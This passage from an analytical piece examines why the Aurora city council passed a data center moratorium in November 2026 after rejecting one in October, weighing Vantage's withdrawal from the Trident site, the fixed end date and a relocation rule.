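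Vantage then gave up the Windler site. The Denver Focal's *Vantage Data Centers Abandons Trident Site in Aurora* (2026) reported the withdrawal on November 24, citing the Denver television station 9News. The exact date is unclear, but the company probably decided before the council voted on the evening of November 23. Harford reported that Coffman said that evening, "I'm just grateful that the nightmare is over with and that you prevailed." The remark suggests that Vantage had already decided, because a halt to new applications would not have ended the matter for Trident's neighbors if the project had still been under review. Dan Bergander of Join Unite also spoke of the moratorium as still to come when Vantage decided to move.

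Harford attributed the company's withdrawal to community concerns about nearby neighborhoods, while The Denver Focal linked it to pressure over energy use and transparency. Harford's account is more convincing because she had covered the dispute since September, whereas The Denver Focal's article was a short summary that omitted the project's location and size. Moving the data center would also help people who did not want to live beside it, but would not reduce its energy use, since it would need about as much power at another site.

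It is also unclear whether Vantage still plans to build in Aurora. The Denver Focal said the company was dropping the project, while Harford wrote only that it had abandoned the site.

### What changed in two weeks

Residents' anger does not by itself explain why the result changed between November 9 and November 23. It was already strong on September 28, and it was audible in the room when the council rejected the moratorium on October 26. The pressure may have built up until some members gave way, but there is no sign that it increased suddenly in mid-November.

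Pressure probably mattered more through its effect on Vantage. According to Harford, the company left because of the neighbors. Aurora's rules had not forced it to leave, and its legal position at Windler was fairly strong. Its departure changed the choice in front of the council.

Before the withdrawal, voting for a moratorium risked a lawsuit over Trident and might have disrupted Vantage's search for another site. The withdrawal removed both problems, at least if the moratorium left the company somewhere to build. Members who had opposed the October version for those reasons could vote yes in November.

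The withdrawal also weakened the case for a moratorium. The project that had brought residents to the council was leaving, so members who disliked moratoriums in principle had a good excuse to vote no again. The measure still passed, which suggests that at least some of October's opponents objected to the risks around Trident or the terms of the moratorium, rather than to any pause at all.

The clearest change in those terms is the end date. Coffman was still asking for an indefinite moratorium in late October, and the one that passed runs through September 2027. Some opponents in August had worried about driving businesses away, and City Manager Jason Batchelor had said that data centers had generated more than $24 million in revenue. A moratorium threatens future projects rather than revenue from data centers already operating, and a developer can plan around a delay of known length more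 easily than one that might never end.

How much the end date mattered depends on what Wiles was asking for in the August vote. If it was a six-month moratorium, Gardner and his allies had already rejected one with an end date, and a shorter one than they were offered in November, so the date alone would be a poor explanation for any change of mind. If it was an indefinite pause, the council may never have voted on a fixed-term moratorium before November, and the date could have made a large difference.

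The relocation rule may have mattered as much. If it allowed Trident to move, the council could give residents the distance they wanted without forcing Vantage out of the city. Members who cared most about business might then have accepted a moratorium as part of the bargain. The two measures came forward together, which fits this explanation well, but it rests on a guess about what the relocation rule said.

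The setback was still unfinished on November 23, which also undermined the argument that had defeated Wiles. A member who had sincerely expected quick rules had good reason to reconsider. But this was nearly as true on November 9, so the delay better explains why opponents might have been open to a pause than why they accepted one when they did.

The withdrawal and the redrafted terms therefore best explain the timing, with residents' pressure behind the withdrawal. The evidence does not show how much each factor contributed.

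The November debate seems to have been short. Sentinel Colorado published its story on the October rejection at 11:39 p.m. and its story on the November passage at 7:26 p.m. The earlier time suggests that members had settled most of their differences beforehand, though a newspaper can publish at any point in a meeting.

The only explanation on record for the members' votes is Coffman's "you prevailed," which credits the residents who had spent two months fighting the project. The remark may well have been sincere, but Coffman had supported a moratorium since October, so it does not explain why anyone else changed their vote. None of the August opponents appears to have given a public reason for accepting a moratorium in November, and it is not certain that any of them accepted one.

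### The November moratorium

The moratorium lasts about ten months, longer than the six months Wiles reportedly sought in August and slightly shorter than Denver's one-year halt. It will end about four months after Denver's. It applies to new data centers in most of the city, though apparently not to Microsoft's.

Several of the moratorium's terms are unclear, including whether it ends early if the council finishes its rules and whether the council can extend it. These terms matter because the setback was due to take effect in January. If the moratorium runs its full length, developers whose sites meet the new setback will still have to wait more than eight months.

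The council may need that time for other rules. According to The Denver Focal, members were expected to consider how data centers should disclose and offset their energy and water use, and what benefits developers should provide to the community. That is probably the kind of work Wiles had in mind in August, when she asked for time to "get things right before we get too far down the road".
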